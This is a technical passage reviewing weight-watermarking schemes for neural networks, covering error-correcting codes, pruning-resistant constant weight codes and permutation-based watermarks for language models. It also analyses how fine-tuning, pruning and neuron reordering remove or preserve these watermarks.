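The preamble detects weight decay as well as random drift, because any loss of signal lowers the gain.

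Step 4 is called belief propagation. In a group of six, the estimate for one bit is

L_group = 2 artanh(Π tanh(Lⱼ/2))

where the product runs over the log-odds Lⱼ of the other five. Suppose that σ = 0.8 and that a bit which should be 1 reads −0.1, so its own log-odds are −0.31. The other five bits in the group read 1.2, −0.9, 1.0, −1.3 and 0.8. Three of them look like ones, so the doubtful bit must be a 1 to make the number even. The formula gives this estimate a weight of 1.50, and the total becomes 1.19, or odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of a 1. The bit's other two groups then add their own estimates.

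A wrong value of σ would distort the estimate. If the decoder used σ = 0.4, the same five readings would give an estimate of 9.7, or odds of about 16,000 to 1. With one misread bit among the five, the decoder would then assign the wrong answer for the group a probability close to 1.

The extra information lets the code tolerate more errors. According to *Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes (A Survey)*, very long codes of this type can handle a raw error rate of about 7% with a simple decoder that uses only signs, and 8.9% with one that can also treat weak readings as unknown. With full belief propagation, *Spatially Coupled LDPC Codes Constructed from Protographs* (2014) gives a threshold of σ = 0.881, which corresponds to a raw error rate of 12.8%. The theoretical limit for any code of rate 1/2 is σ = 0.979, or 15.4%. A 304-bit codeword is short, so decoding will sometimes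 fail even at error rates below these thresholds.

### What survived in the experiments

Marking four small networks with the 152-bit text hardly changed their performance. The language model's score is perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Network and task | Before marking | After marking |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, images (CIFAR-10) | 84.35% | 84.30% |
| Four-layer network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.57% | 97.45% |
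| Convolutional network, sounds (ESC-50) | 57.77% | 57.32% |
| Recurrent language model (WikiText-2) | 155.59 | 154.63 |

The networks were not strong. Uchida and colleagues' classifier had reached about 92% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and a network that starts with low accuracy is a weak test of how much watermarking reduces it.

To test fine-tuning, Pagnotta and colleagues trained each network on 40,000 images for 100 epochs (passes through the data), watermarked it, and trained it for another 100 epochs on 10,000 new images. The digit network carried the text, and VGG-16 carried a one-kilobyte image, which took up more than 16,000 bits after coding. In a harder test, they split the data into two sets of 30,000, trained on one, watermarked the network, and then trained on the other for 1,000 epochs. They checked the watermark after every epoch and always read the whole identifier correctly.

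A thousand epochs is far more than most people would use for fine-tuning, but the number of epochs does not determine how far the weights drift. The paper infers large changes to the weights from the rise in accuracy during retraining, but it reports neither a drift length to compare with the formula nor the weight-decay setting for these runs. Weight decay held at the typical values above for 1,000 epochs would have halved an unprotected watermark about 17 times, so the runs probably used much less.

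Pagnotta and colleagues also tried *REFIT* (2019), a method designed to remove watermarks. It fine-tunes a stolen network with a learning-rate schedule meant to erase the watermark, and offers two additions to preserve accuracy when the attacker has little training data. One is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the task. The other is unlabelled data, which the stolen network can label. They ran the basic method on VGG-16 alone, with each addition and with both, for as many epochs as the original training. The watermark signal weakened slightly, and more with unlabelled data than with basic fine-tuning, but they still read the watermark correctly every time.

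*REFIT* reports defeating four earlier watermarks. Three of them are query-only watermarks, which rely on responses that further training can make a network forget. For a watermark spread over the weights, *REFIT* is just another source of mostly undirected drift. The two kinds of watermark therefore have different weaknesses, and an attack aimed at the spread signal would be a better test of the spread watermark.

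For pruning, they zeroed increasing shares of VGG-16's weights. They report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20 log₁₀(1/σ), which gives a raw bit error rate of Q(1/σ).

| Weights pruned | Classification accuracy | Identifier bits correct | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied raw bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.32% | 100% | 34.61 dB | practically 0 |
| 50% | 80.66% | 100% | 34.30 dB | practically 0 |
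| 75% | 10.02% | 100% | 29.86 dB | practically 0 |
| 90% | 10.00% | 100% | 26.17 dB | practically 0 |
| 95% | 10.00% | 100% | 22.06 dB | practically 0 |
| 99% | 10.00% | 100% | 12.47 dB | 0.001% |
| 99.75% | 10.00% | 90.32% | 2.07 dB | 10% |
| 99.99% | 10.00% | 0.00% | −6.27 dB | 31% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at 75% pruning the network did no better than chance, while the identifier was still intact. The paper doesn't describe any retraining after pruning. Retraining could restore some accuracy and would add drift. At 99.75% pruning, the result still passed the paper's ownership test, which requires 90% of the bits to be correct. But about 15 of the 152 bits were wrong, so a digital signature would have failed. The 0.00% in the last row presumably means that decoding failed, because random guesses would get about half of the bits right.

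The abstract of the *TATTOOED* conference version repeats the claim that the watermark survives when 99% of the weights are altered. That percentage is less informative than it sounds, because fine-tuning usually alters nearly every weight slightly. Robustness is better judged by how far and in which direction the weights move overall, and by how much of the watermark remains.

In a test for false matches, Pagnotta and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks and marked 50 of them with the image. The reader correctly classified all 100 as marked or unmarked. With only 50 unmarked networks, the test can't rule out a false-match rate of up to about 6%, but chance matches should be much rarer. If an unrelated network yields random bits, the probability of matching at least 90% of even the 152-bit text is below 10⁻²¹.

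### Whether the code or the spreading did the work

None of these experiments shows a benefit from the error-correcting code. Pagnotta and colleagues report no run without it. The pruning results suggest that the code had nothing to correct until more than 99% of the weights were removed. At 99% pruning, an uncoded 152-bit identifier would have survived intact about 99.8% of the time. In the 99.75% row, the only one where the code could have made a visible difference, the raw error rate was about 10%, and 9.7% of the bits were still wrong after decoding.

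In principle the code should help, though much less than the spreading does. Suppose the watermark in the 198,656-weight network has a fixed length. Without a code or preamble, it carries 152 bits instead of 504, so each bit gets a stronger signal. By the formula, the uncoded identifier then survives 99% of the time if the drift is at most 9.4 times the watermark's length. A coded identifier would reach the 12.8% threshold when the drift is 17.5 times that length. The code therefore increases the tolerable drift by a factor of at most 1.9, and by less at a code length of only 304 bits. Spreading an uncoded identifier over four times as many weights would double the tolerable drift.

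A code is more useful when the owner cannot add weights, for example because the identifier has to fit into one small layer. It also adds little overhead. But this watermark's survival through 1,000 epochs is evidence for spreading, and the watermark would probably have survived without LDPC.

### A strength that does not fit the results

The paper gives γ = 0.09 for all of its main tests. With 304 codeword bits and 200 preamble bits, each weight would change by 0.09 times the sum of 504 random signs, typically about 2.0 in either direction. For the one-kilobyte image, the typical change would be more than 11. Weights in networks like these are usually well below 1, so random changes of that size should destroy the network's accuracy. But the paper reports almost no loss of accuracy, and the distribution of weights looks nearly the same before and after marking.

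A misprint could explain this. Pagnotta and colleagues searched strengths from 0.0001 to 0.09, and a strength of 0.0009 would give a plausible change of 0.02 per weight. The published pseudocode does not settle the question, because each pass of its loop starts again from the original weights. Followed literally, it would store only the last bit.

However, the pruning results suggest that the watermark changed the weights by a large amount. Reading the watermark involves subtracting the original weights, so each weight that pruning has set to zero leaves the negative of its original value, which adds noise. If the watermark's changes had been about as large as the original weights, the signal-to-noise ratio should have fallen by about 23 dB as random pruning increased from 25% to 95% of the weights. It fell by only 12.6 dB, close to the 11.8 dB expected if the original weights added no noise.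 Either the changes were much larger than the original weights, or the watermark reader skipped weights that pruning had set to zero, a sensible step that the published procedure does not include.

The difference affects how strong the retraining results are as evidence. A watermark that moved every weight by 2 would survive almost any training, so survival would be meaningful evidence of robustness if the weights had moved by only 0.02. The team's released code should show which strength they used. Until someone checks it, the formula is better supported than the experiments.

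The later test on a language model avoids this problem because Brown and colleagues tied the watermark's strength to the size of the weights. In a matrix of ten million weights, their watermark would change a typical weight by less than 5% of the weights' standard deviation. They report that the signal-to-noise ratio moved very little during fine-tuning. The drift per weight would have to reach about three times the weights' standard deviation to raise the error rate to 3%, according to the formula. This favours the simpler explanation for their full recovery, that the error rate was far below 3%.

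## Codes designed for pruning

Pruning does more damage than fine-tuning, but an owner who expects it can more easily predict which weights it will affect. It usually removes the smallest weights, often more than half of the total, and leaves the large ones unchanged.

If a watermark stores each bit in the sign of one weight, pruning that weight erases the bit, because the resulting zero doesn't reveal the original sign. Kuribayashi, Yasui and colleagues (2021), in *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code*, argue that codes for filling in erasures are unsuitable here because so many symbols disappear at once. This claim is too strong, because if pruning erases a share R of the symbols at random, long codes can still work at any rate below 1 − R. At 97% pruning, 128 bits would need at least 4,267 weights, a small part of a layer with two million. Retraining,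 which usually follows pruning, is a larger difficulty. If the zeroed weights become nonzero again, whoever extracts the watermark can no longer tell which signs to ignore.

Their alternative lets a weight of zero represent a valid bit. A weight with a large absolute value stands for a 1, and one with a small absolute value stands for a 0. A small weight that pruning sets to zero therefore still reads as a 0.

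### Encoding an identifier

The scheme uses a constant weight code, in which every codeword of length L has exactly α ones. ("Weight" here means the number of ones in a codeword, not a network weight.) The decoder doesn't need a fixed threshold between large and small network weights, because it can read the α largest as ones. The code can carry k bits if the number of such codewords, C(L,α), is at least 2ᵏ.

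With L = 7 and α = 2 there are 21 codewords, enough to encode four bits, the same as the Hamming code of that length. An algorithm that Schalkwijk published in 1972 numbers the codewords, so the owner doesn't have to store a list of them. To encode 1011, the owner reads it as the binary number 11 and works down from position 6 to position 0. At position p, with ℓ ones still to place, there are C(p,ℓ) ways to place them all in positions below p. If the remaining number is at least C(p,ℓ), the owner puts a 1 at position p and subtracts C(p,ℓ) from the number. Otherwise the owner puts a 0 there.

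| Position p | Ones to place ℓ | C(p,ℓ) | Number left | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ones are at positions 1 and 5. To decode, the reader adds C(1,1) for the first and C(5,2) for the second, which gives 1 + 10 = 11, or 1011 in binary.

To write the codeword, the owner uses a secret key to select seven weights and applies two thresholds, T1 and a lower T0. If a weight that should be a 1 has a magnitude below T1, the owner raises the magnitude to T1 and keeps the sign. If a weight that should be a 0 has a magnitude above T0, the owner lowers the magnitude to T0. The other weights stay the same, and the owner reapplies the rule as training continues. The table uses T1 = 0.026 and T0 = 0.013, and its last row shows what remains after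 pruning every weight with a magnitude below 0.02.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original weight | 0.004 | −0.019 | 0.021 | −0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| Marked weight | 0.004 | −0.026 | 0.013 | −0.008 | 0.011 | 0.026 | −0.013 |
| After pruning | 0 | −0.026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 0 |

Five of the seven weights are gone, but the two largest are still at positions 1 and 5.

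### Choosing the thresholds

T1 has to be high enough that pruning does not reach the ones. Suppose that the layer's weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Pruning with a cutoff c removes every weight between −c and c, which is a share

R = 1 − 2Q(c/σ)

of the layer, where Q(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The ones survive as long as c is below T1. To withstand pruning up to a target rate R̄, the owner sets c = T1 and R = R̄ and solves for T1:

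T1 = σQ⁻¹((1 − R̄)/2)

The formula divides by 2 because pruning leaves both tails of the distribution, the large positive and the large negative weights. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) omitted this division, and the paper that followed, *Coded DNN Watermark* (Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022), added it. For a target pruning rate of 97.2%, the correct threshold is 2.20σ. The earlier formula gives 1.92σ, which would withstand pruning only up to 94.5%.

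For 128 bits, one of the codes in both papers has α = 20 and L = 722, so 97.2% of its positions are zeros. If R̄ is also set to 97.2%, about 2.8% of the layer's ordinary weights exceed T1 too, with the side benefit that the 722 marked weights contain about as many large ones as any random selection would.

Any T0 below T1 is enough to withstand pruning alone. The gap is meant to absorb drift, and a wider gap requires changing the weights more.

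### Results on VGG16 and ResNet50

Yasui and colleagues replaced the final layers of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, and trained the networks to recognise 17 kinds of flower. They wrote 128-bit identifiers into the first of the new layers, which has 2.1 million weights in VGG16 and 13.1 million in ResNet50. They drew that layer's starting weights from a uniform distribution between −U and U instead of a normal distribution, which simplifies the threshold to T1 = R̄U, and set T0 to half of T1. They tried ten random identifiers with each of four codes. The table gives the results for α = 20 and L = 722.

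| | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Pruning rate it was set for | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Highest rate with no failures | 97% | 92% |
| Failures one point higher | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Failures at the highest safe rate, after retraining | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Test accuracy without watermark | 90.71% | 92.88% |
| Test accuracy with watermark | 90.88% | 93.00% |

Failures go from none to total within one percentage point because of the writing rule. Most of the weights chosen to be ones start below T1, so the rule sets them to exactly T1, and a pruning cutoff slightly above T1 removes nearly all of them at once.

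The other three codes failed at the same pruning rates. These results suggest that T1 alone determines how much pruning the watermark survives, although Yasui and colleagues write that α and L do. A code with only 95.9% zeros survived 97% pruning on VGG16, and one with 99.1% zeros failed at 98%, because all four used the same T1.

Retraining the pruned networks for five epochs made little difference on VGG16, where one identifier in 40 became unreadable at 97% pruning. On ResNet50, 34 of 40 were unreadable at 91% pruning and 31 of 40 at 92%. Yasui and colleagues suspect that the new layer in ResNet50 is more sensitive to retraining, but its smaller weights may be enough to explain the failures. The standard starting range is narrower for larger layers, so T1 was 0.010 on ResNet50 and 0.026 on VGG16. An identifier becomes unreadable as soon as the weight for one of its 702 zeros is larger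 than the weight for one of its 20 ones, so the same drift does more harm when the weights are smaller.

At 93% pruning of ResNet50, no identifier was readable before retraining, but with the shortest code, four in ten were readable after it. Retraining cannot restore information that pruning has removed, so the two tests probably used separately trained networks with slightly different weights.

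The accuracy figures are reassuring but not surprising, because the watermark constrains only one in 2,900 weights of the VGG16 layer. The differences in the table amount to less than one image in a test set of about 340.

The high pruning rates matter less if a copy pruned that heavily is no longer useful. In the experiments with TATTOOED, a different VGG-16 network did no better than chance at 75% pruning. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* reports that pruning 30% of an image classifier raised its test error well above the usual 8.73%, while the watermark survived much heavier pruning. Yasui and colleagues apparently counted the pruning rate within the marked layer only, which harms the network less than pruning 97% of all its weights. A single cutoff for the whole network would also test the watermark differently, because layers with small weights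 would lose a larger share of them. In ResNet50, any cutoff above 0.010 would remove the watermark's ones, however little it removed elsewhere.

The writing rule also makes many of the marked weights easy to find. Followed literally, it sets the weights for about 360 of the 702 zeros in the VGG16 layer to exactly 0.013 or −0.013. An attacker who looks for repeated values would find many of the marked weights without the key, even if, as Yasui and colleagues argue, the attacker could not pick out the 20 ones among the roughly 51,000 weights above T1. The owner could prevent this by choosing random sizes above T1 for the ones and below T0 for the zeros.

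### Robustness without error correction

The scheme's code cannot correct even a single error because its minimum distance is 2. All codewords have the same number of ones, so any two differ in at least two positions, and some differ in exactly two.

In the seven-weight example, suppose that fine-tuning shrinks the weight at position 1 from −0.026 to −0.020 and raises the one at position 2 from 0.013 to 0.021. Both changes are smaller than the gap between the thresholds, but the two largest weights are now at positions 2 and 5, so the reader gets 2 + 10 = 12, or 1100 instead of 1011. Counting the ones could in principle reveal a single flipped bit, but it can't reveal an error here because a reader who always takes the α largest weights always finds the right number of ones.

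Mapping ones to large weights and zeros to small weights protects the watermark only if pruning removes the smallest weights first. If someone instead removes 10% of the weights at random, the probability that all 20 weights holding ones survive is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Removing a tenth of one layer would probably do the network little harm. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested random pruning on a language model with four watermarks. All four were intact at 40% pruning, and at 60% the worst still had 84% of its bits right.

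Newer pruning methods fall somewhere between these cases. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes pruning by size alone as cruder than Wanda and SparseGPT, two common methods for language models that also use the network's behavior on sample data. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the inputs it receives, so it can remove a weight above T1 if that weight's inputs are weak. If each such weight in the identifier has a 5% chance of removal, the whole identifier survives only 36% of the time.

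The constant weight code may not be needed even for ordinary pruning. An owner could take 128 weights, give each a magnitude of at least T1, and store one bit in its sign. These weights would survive the same pruning and tolerate more drift, because flipping a sign takes a change of T1, while a zero and a one can swap after changes that add up to T1 − T0, half as much. The constant weight code needs only 20 large weights instead of 128, but this difference is small in a layer that already has 51,000.

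Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, rely on size in a different way and use no error-correcting code either. Before training, they set a secret selection of weights to large values, spread each bit over many of them, and freeze them while the rest of the network learns around them. To make the frozen weights hard to notice, they give them the same type of distribution as the others, with a spread one to two times as wide. Each bit is read by projecting the weights onto its part of a secret sequence, as in other spread-spectrum watermarks. Since a frozen weight equals its sequence value times +1 or −1, every surviving weight contributes with the correct sign and a pruned one contributes nothing. The bit therefore survives if any of its weights does. If the spread equals that of ordinary weights, a bit needs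 about 300 weights to survive 97% pruning reliably, or 38,400 for 128 bits. That is many more than 722, but it also protects against random pruning, and the added weights help against retraining.

### Convolutional layers and later versions

People who adapt an image classifier to a new task often discard its final layers, along with any watermark in them. In *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023) therefore moved the scheme into the convolutional layers, which are usually kept. They tested 256-bit identifiers in nine convolutional layers each of VGG16, ResNet50 and XceptionNet, one layer at a time. Weights in these layers are close to normally distributed, but their spread differs between layers, so the owner ranks the layer's weights by size and sets T1 to the value at the target rate in that ranking. The marked weights stay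 frozen during training.

Accuracy did not clearly change except in XceptionNet, where marking the early layers lowered it slightly. Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik report that they read every codeword correctly after up to 99% pruning, and again after a few epochs of retraining. They attribute the retraining result to the gap between T1 and T0, which was much larger than the changes from retraining. This result also fits the 2022 suggestion that using lower layers would avoid the failures on ResNet50.

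The 99% figure is harder to reconcile with the design. Of the four 256-bit codes in the 2022 paper, only the sparsest, with α = 32 and L = 3,307, has a target rate that high. The others have targets between 96.1% and 98.2%, and with T1 set to match, they should fail before pruning reaches 99%. A single cutoff for the whole network could explain the result if the marked layers had relatively large weights, because those layers would then lose less than 99% of their weights.

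The 2023 version also checks whether a watermark is present, because the α largest weights of any network give some codeword, even if the network is unmarked. In a marked network, none of the selected weights should lie between T0 and T1. With normally distributed weights and T1 = 2.20σ, about 176 of 722 would lie there by chance, so an empty range is strong evidence of a watermark. But heavy pruning empties the same range in an unmarked network, because pruning 97% of the weights sets everything below 2.17σ to zero. The reported tests used freshly trained networks, so they don't show how often the check would wrongly accept a pruned, unmarked one.

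Neither paper by Yasui and colleagues nor the 2023 extension adds error correction, though the 2021 and 2022 papers both name it as a next step. Kuribayashi's later slides, *プルーニングに対する耐性を高めるための重み一定符号化による深層学習モデル保護用電子透かし*, still present the original code. They compare it with three earlier schemes and list random pruning rates that those schemes survived, but give no such rate for the constant weight code.

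A correcting version would not be hard to build with a construction that William Kautz and Richard Singleton published in 1964. It would divide 2,560 weights into 40 groups of 64 and make one weight in each group large. The position of that weight would encode a six-bit symbol. A Reed–Solomon code, which works on symbols instead of single bits, could then carry 132 bits in the 40 symbols and recover up to 18 missing symbols, wherever they fall. Ordinary pruning below T1 would still do no damage. If random pruning removed a group's large weight, only small values would remain, which would show that the symbol was lost. At a random pruning rate of 30%, this identifier would survive about 98% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the original code with 20 ones.

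Xu and colleagues describe a later watermark for language models that does use Reed–Solomon codewords. It stores them in the order of the network's internal parts, such as its attention heads, rather than in the size of its weights.

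## Changes that move the weights but not the network's behaviour

An error-correcting code or a long enough spreading sequence can tolerate the errors that fine-tuning and pruning usually cause. Other changes can flip half of an identifier's bits without changing any of the network's outputs, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

### Swapping and scaling two neurons

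A hidden neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. In many networks it passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The next layer multiplies that output by an outgoing weight. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

| | Input weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2, −1 | 3 |
| Neuron B | −1, 4 | 1 |

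For the inputs 3 and 2, neuron A computes 6 − 2 = 4 and neuron B computes −3 + 8 = 5. The network's output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17.

If someone stores B before A, the output is still 17, and the outputs for all other inputs stay the same too, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But all six positions in the file now hold a different number. If the owner had stored one bit in the sign of each input weight, the identifier 1001 would now read 0110, with every bit wrong.

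Scaling can also change the weights without changing the network's output. Multiplying A's input weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 makes A compute 40 instead of 4, but it still contributes 40 × 0.3 = 12 to the output. This preserves the signs of the weights but destroys a watermark that depends on their size. In a constant weight code with one large weight among these four, the large weight is B's 4 before scaling and A's 20 after it.

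A layer with N hidden neurons has N! possible orderings. After a random reordering, each sign of a spreading sequence is matched with the wrong weight, so about half of the bits come out wrong. No code can recover an identifier at that error rate. The network loses no accuracy, which counts against any argument that removing a watermark must reduce accuracy.

Averaging the filters, as Uchida and colleagues did, protects only against reordering the filters in the marked layer. If someone reorders the filters in the layer before it, the inputs to every filter in the marked layer change places, and so do the averaged weights.

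### An identifier in the order of the neurons

An owner can also use such changes to store a watermark. Luan, Wei and colleagues did this in the 2025 paper *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, storing an identifier in the order of a language model's parts and protecting it with an error-correcting code. Pierre Fernandez and colleagues had used orderings as watermarks a year earlier, but without such a code.

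Large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which uses several heads in parallel to combine information from different words, and a feed-forward layer of hidden neurons. The owner can reorder the heads and the hidden neurons in every block. The owner can also reorder the entries of the vectors that pass between blocks, but only once for the whole model. Each set that can be reordered is a slot, so Llama3.2-1B, which has 16 blocks, has 2 × 16 + 1 = 33 slots.

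Each slot holds one symbol of a generalized Reed–Solomon code. The k symbols of the identifier become the coefficients of a polynomial f. The owner evaluates f at n different points eᵢ and multiplies each result by a nonzero factor vᵢ, keeping the points and factors secret:

cᵢ = vᵢ f(eᵢ)

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with q elements in which division works as usual. Two different polynomials with k coefficients can agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any two codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 positions. The code can therefore repair E errors and S erasures together whenever

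2E + S ≤ n − k

Luan and colleagues made n − k as large as possible while allowing for at least ten million identifiers and keeping the chance of overlooking a damaged symbol to at most 1 in 10,000.

| Model | Slots n | Bits per symbol | Identifier symbols k | Erasures it can repair | Time to write / read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 33 | 24 | 1 | 32 | 1.4 s / 6.7 s |
| Llama3.2-3B | 57 | 8 | 3 | 54 | 2.0 s / 18.4 s |
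| Llama2-7B | 65 | 24 | 1 | 64 | 4.0 s / 33.7 s |
| Gemma-7B | 57 | 24 | 1 | 56 | 7.6 s / 228 s |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65 | 24 | 1 | 64 | 4.8 s / 52.7 s |
| Ministral-8B | 73 | 24 | 1 | 72 | 4.5 s / 45.7 s |

In five of the six models, k = 1, so the polynomial is a constant and the code is a repetition code. Each slot holds the same 24-bit identifier multiplied by a different secret factor, and one intact slot is enough to recover the identifier. Llama3.2-3B needs three intact slots because its heads have fewer possible orderings, which leaves room for only eight bits per symbol.

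The owner represents each symbol by an ordering that moves every element. Otherwise, someone who compared several recipients' copies might notice parts that never move and learn some of the original order. Four heads have 24 orderings, and nine of them move every head. If there are four symbols, the owner lists these nine in numerical order and uses every second one, so the symbols become 2341, 3142, 3421 and 4312.

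The gaps help the reader detect damage. A random reshuffle of the four heads gives one of the four permitted orderings only one time in six. In Llama3.2-1B, where 32 heads form eight groups of four that must stay together, the chance is about 1 in 260 million. The reader can therefore treat nearly every reshuffled slot as an erasure instead of an error.

In exact arithmetic, reordering does not change the model's answers. In practice, models run with 16-bit numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounding. Perplexity rose by at most 0.001. The model's top-ranked next token changed 0.13% of the time in Llama2-7B, 1.1% to 1.5% in four other models, and 7.7% in Gemma-7B.

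### Reading the order by matching

The owner reads a slot by comparing the copy with the original, unmarked weights. Each column of a weight matrix belongs to one neuron, and the copy's matrix is the original with its columns reordered and some drift added. The owner computes the distance between every column of the copy and every column of the original, then looks for the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance.

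This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of d workers a different job at the lowest total cost. A standard algorithm finds the best matching in a number of steps that grows as d³, whereas checking all d! matchings would be infeasible for large d.

Suppose someone swaps the two neurons from the example and then fine-tunes the network, which leaves (−0.8, 3.9) and (2.1, −1.2) as the columns of input weights. Matching them to B and A gives a total distance of 0.4, compared with 11.7 for A and B, so the reader concludes that the neurons have changed places.

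Luan and colleagues proved that the matching is correct whenever

smallest distance between two original columns > 2 × largest drift of any column

As with the correction radius of a code, a column that has moved less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour is still closer to its original position than to any other column's. In the example, the original columns are 5.8 apart, so each can drift by any distance less than 2.9.

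A column in a language model has thousands of entries. If the columns were independent random vectors of 2,048 weights, the matching would be guaranteed correct for drift of up to about 0.7 times the typical size of a weight. This limit is for the worst case, in which the drift points straight at another column. Random drift could be twice as large as the weights and the matching would still almost certainly be correct. Real columns are less evenly spaced, but the calculation explains why ordinary changes hardly disturb the order.

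Changes that preserve the network's outputs can also disturb the matching. Luan and colleagues remove the effect of one kind of scaling by giving every row of the matrix a length of one before they compare columns. An attention head uses its query and key weights only through their product, so anyone can change one and cancel the change in the other. They therefore read the order of the heads from the value weights instead. In ten tests per slot with both kinds of change, they read every ordering correctly. However, a head's value and output weights allow a similar exchange, which these tests did not include.

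### What the ordering survives

Luan and colleagues put each of the six models through thirteen changes. They quantized the weights to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, pruned 50% and 70% of them with SparseGPT and with Wanda, and fine-tuned on 1 to 100 million tokens. In 77 of the 78 cases, every symbol was correct. The exception was one wrong symbol in a Llama model after the longest fine-tuning, which the reader detected and the code repaired. (The results table lists it under Llama3.2-1B, while the text attributes it to Llama3.1-8B.)

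The longest fine-tuning is weak evidence because it ruined the models. Llama3.2-1B's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, fell from 53.6% to 52.2% after five million tokens, 37.0% after ten million, and 25.7% after the longest fine-tuning, which is about the level of guessing. All of the runs used LoRA, which trains a small correction to each weight matrix, so they don't show what full fine-tuning would do.

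As with TATTOOED, the code had almost nothing to correct after ordinary changes. It is useful when someone deliberately reshuffles the slots. In two million trials on Llama3.2-1B, Luan and colleagues reshuffled 32 randomly chosen slots out of 33 and recovered the identifier every time. They report the same success for Llama3.2-3B. According to their appendix, the 3B trials reshuffled 56 of 57 slots, which cannot be right for the published code because one intact slot would supply only eight of the identifier's 24 bits. The main text gives the number of reshuffled slots as n − k, or 54, which leaves exactly the three slots the code needs.

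When Luan and colleagues reshuffled every slot, they lost the identifier in all two million trials on each model. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker leaves at least one slot alone, or at least three in Llama3.2-3B. The last slot is no harder to shuffle than the others, and writing the watermark already reorders every slot in seconds. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary can remove the watermark this way.

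None of those trials produced a different valid identifier. By the counting above, the expected number of such identifiers for Llama3.2-1B was only about 0.1. Some kinds of shuffle go undetected more often than uniformly random ones, though in simulations the rate stayed below 1 in 10,000 per slot. When k = 1, the decoder accepts an identifier from a single slot, so an owner worried about false matches could require several slots to agree.

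After a full reshuffle of the columns, the owner would lose the serial number that identifies which recipient leaked the copy, but should still be able to show that the copy derives from the original. The copy's columns would still lie very close to the original columns, in a new order, while an unrelated network's would not.

Watermarks stored in the order of neurons also resist averaging, which weakens TATTOOED. If two recipients average their differently ordered copies, they mix unrelated neurons and break the network. If they first reorder one copy to match the other, the average still carries the identifier of the copy they matched. However, Luan and colleagues expect that merging with other models could disrupt the watermark, which they did not test.

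### Putting shuffled neurons back in order

A watermark in the values of the weights can survive even a complete reshuffle if the owner restores the original order before reading it. *TATTOOED* describes how to do this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of weights and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖)

The owner computes this similarity for every pair of original and copied neurons in a layer. If the first original neuron has a similarity of 1 with the third in the copy, it has moved to third place. After fine-tuning, the matching pairs score slightly below 1, but they are still easy to recognise because two unrelated lists of 2,048 random weights typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

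The owner has to restore the neurons' order layer by layer, starting from the input, because shuffling one layer also reorders the input weights of the next. This requires the original weights of every layer up to the marked one, including layers that carry no watermark. Once the order is restored, the spread-spectrum reader works as before. The paper reports that the whole identifier was recovered after shuffling, but doesn't describe the networks or how they were shuffled.

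Cosine similarity also works on neurons that someone has scaled. A's original weights (2, −1) and its scaled weights (20, −10) have a similarity of exactly 1, and the ratio of their lengths is the scaling factor, 10. An owner could therefore undo the scaling too, although the published procedure restores only the neurons' order.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, restored the neurons' order without the original weights by giving each neuron in the marked layer its own codeword from an error-correcting code. The owner prepares 160 secret inputs that each make every neuron in the layer respond with a value close to either 0 or 2.5. A neuron's 160 responses form its codeword. To realign a copy, the owner runs the same inputs through it and identifies each neuron by matching its responses to the nearest codeword.

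They tested this on layers of 64 and 128 neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Shuffling alone reduced the success rate of four earlier watermarks to zero. For Uchida's watermark in ResNet-18, realignment raised the rate to 95.5% after shuffling, 90.3% after fine-tuning and shuffling, and 74.3% after pruning and shuffling. For these results, they optimised the secret inputs on the original network and on fine-tuned and pruned versions of it. With inputs optimised on the original alone, the last two rates fell to 69.4% and 54.4%.

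Li and colleagues state that the code tolerates wrong responses in up to 40% of the positions. That figure comes from a counting bound, which no code can exceed but which a code may not be able to reach. By the Plotkin bound, any set of 64 codewords of length 160 includes two that differ in at most 81 positions, so no such code can be guaranteed to correct more than 40 wrong positions, or 25%. Even if the errors were random, at 40% the decoder would often mistake one neuron for another.

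Scaling can also defeat this method, because it changes the neurons' responses. Li and colleagues suggest normalising the weights first.

### Quantities that shuffling and scaling leave recoverable

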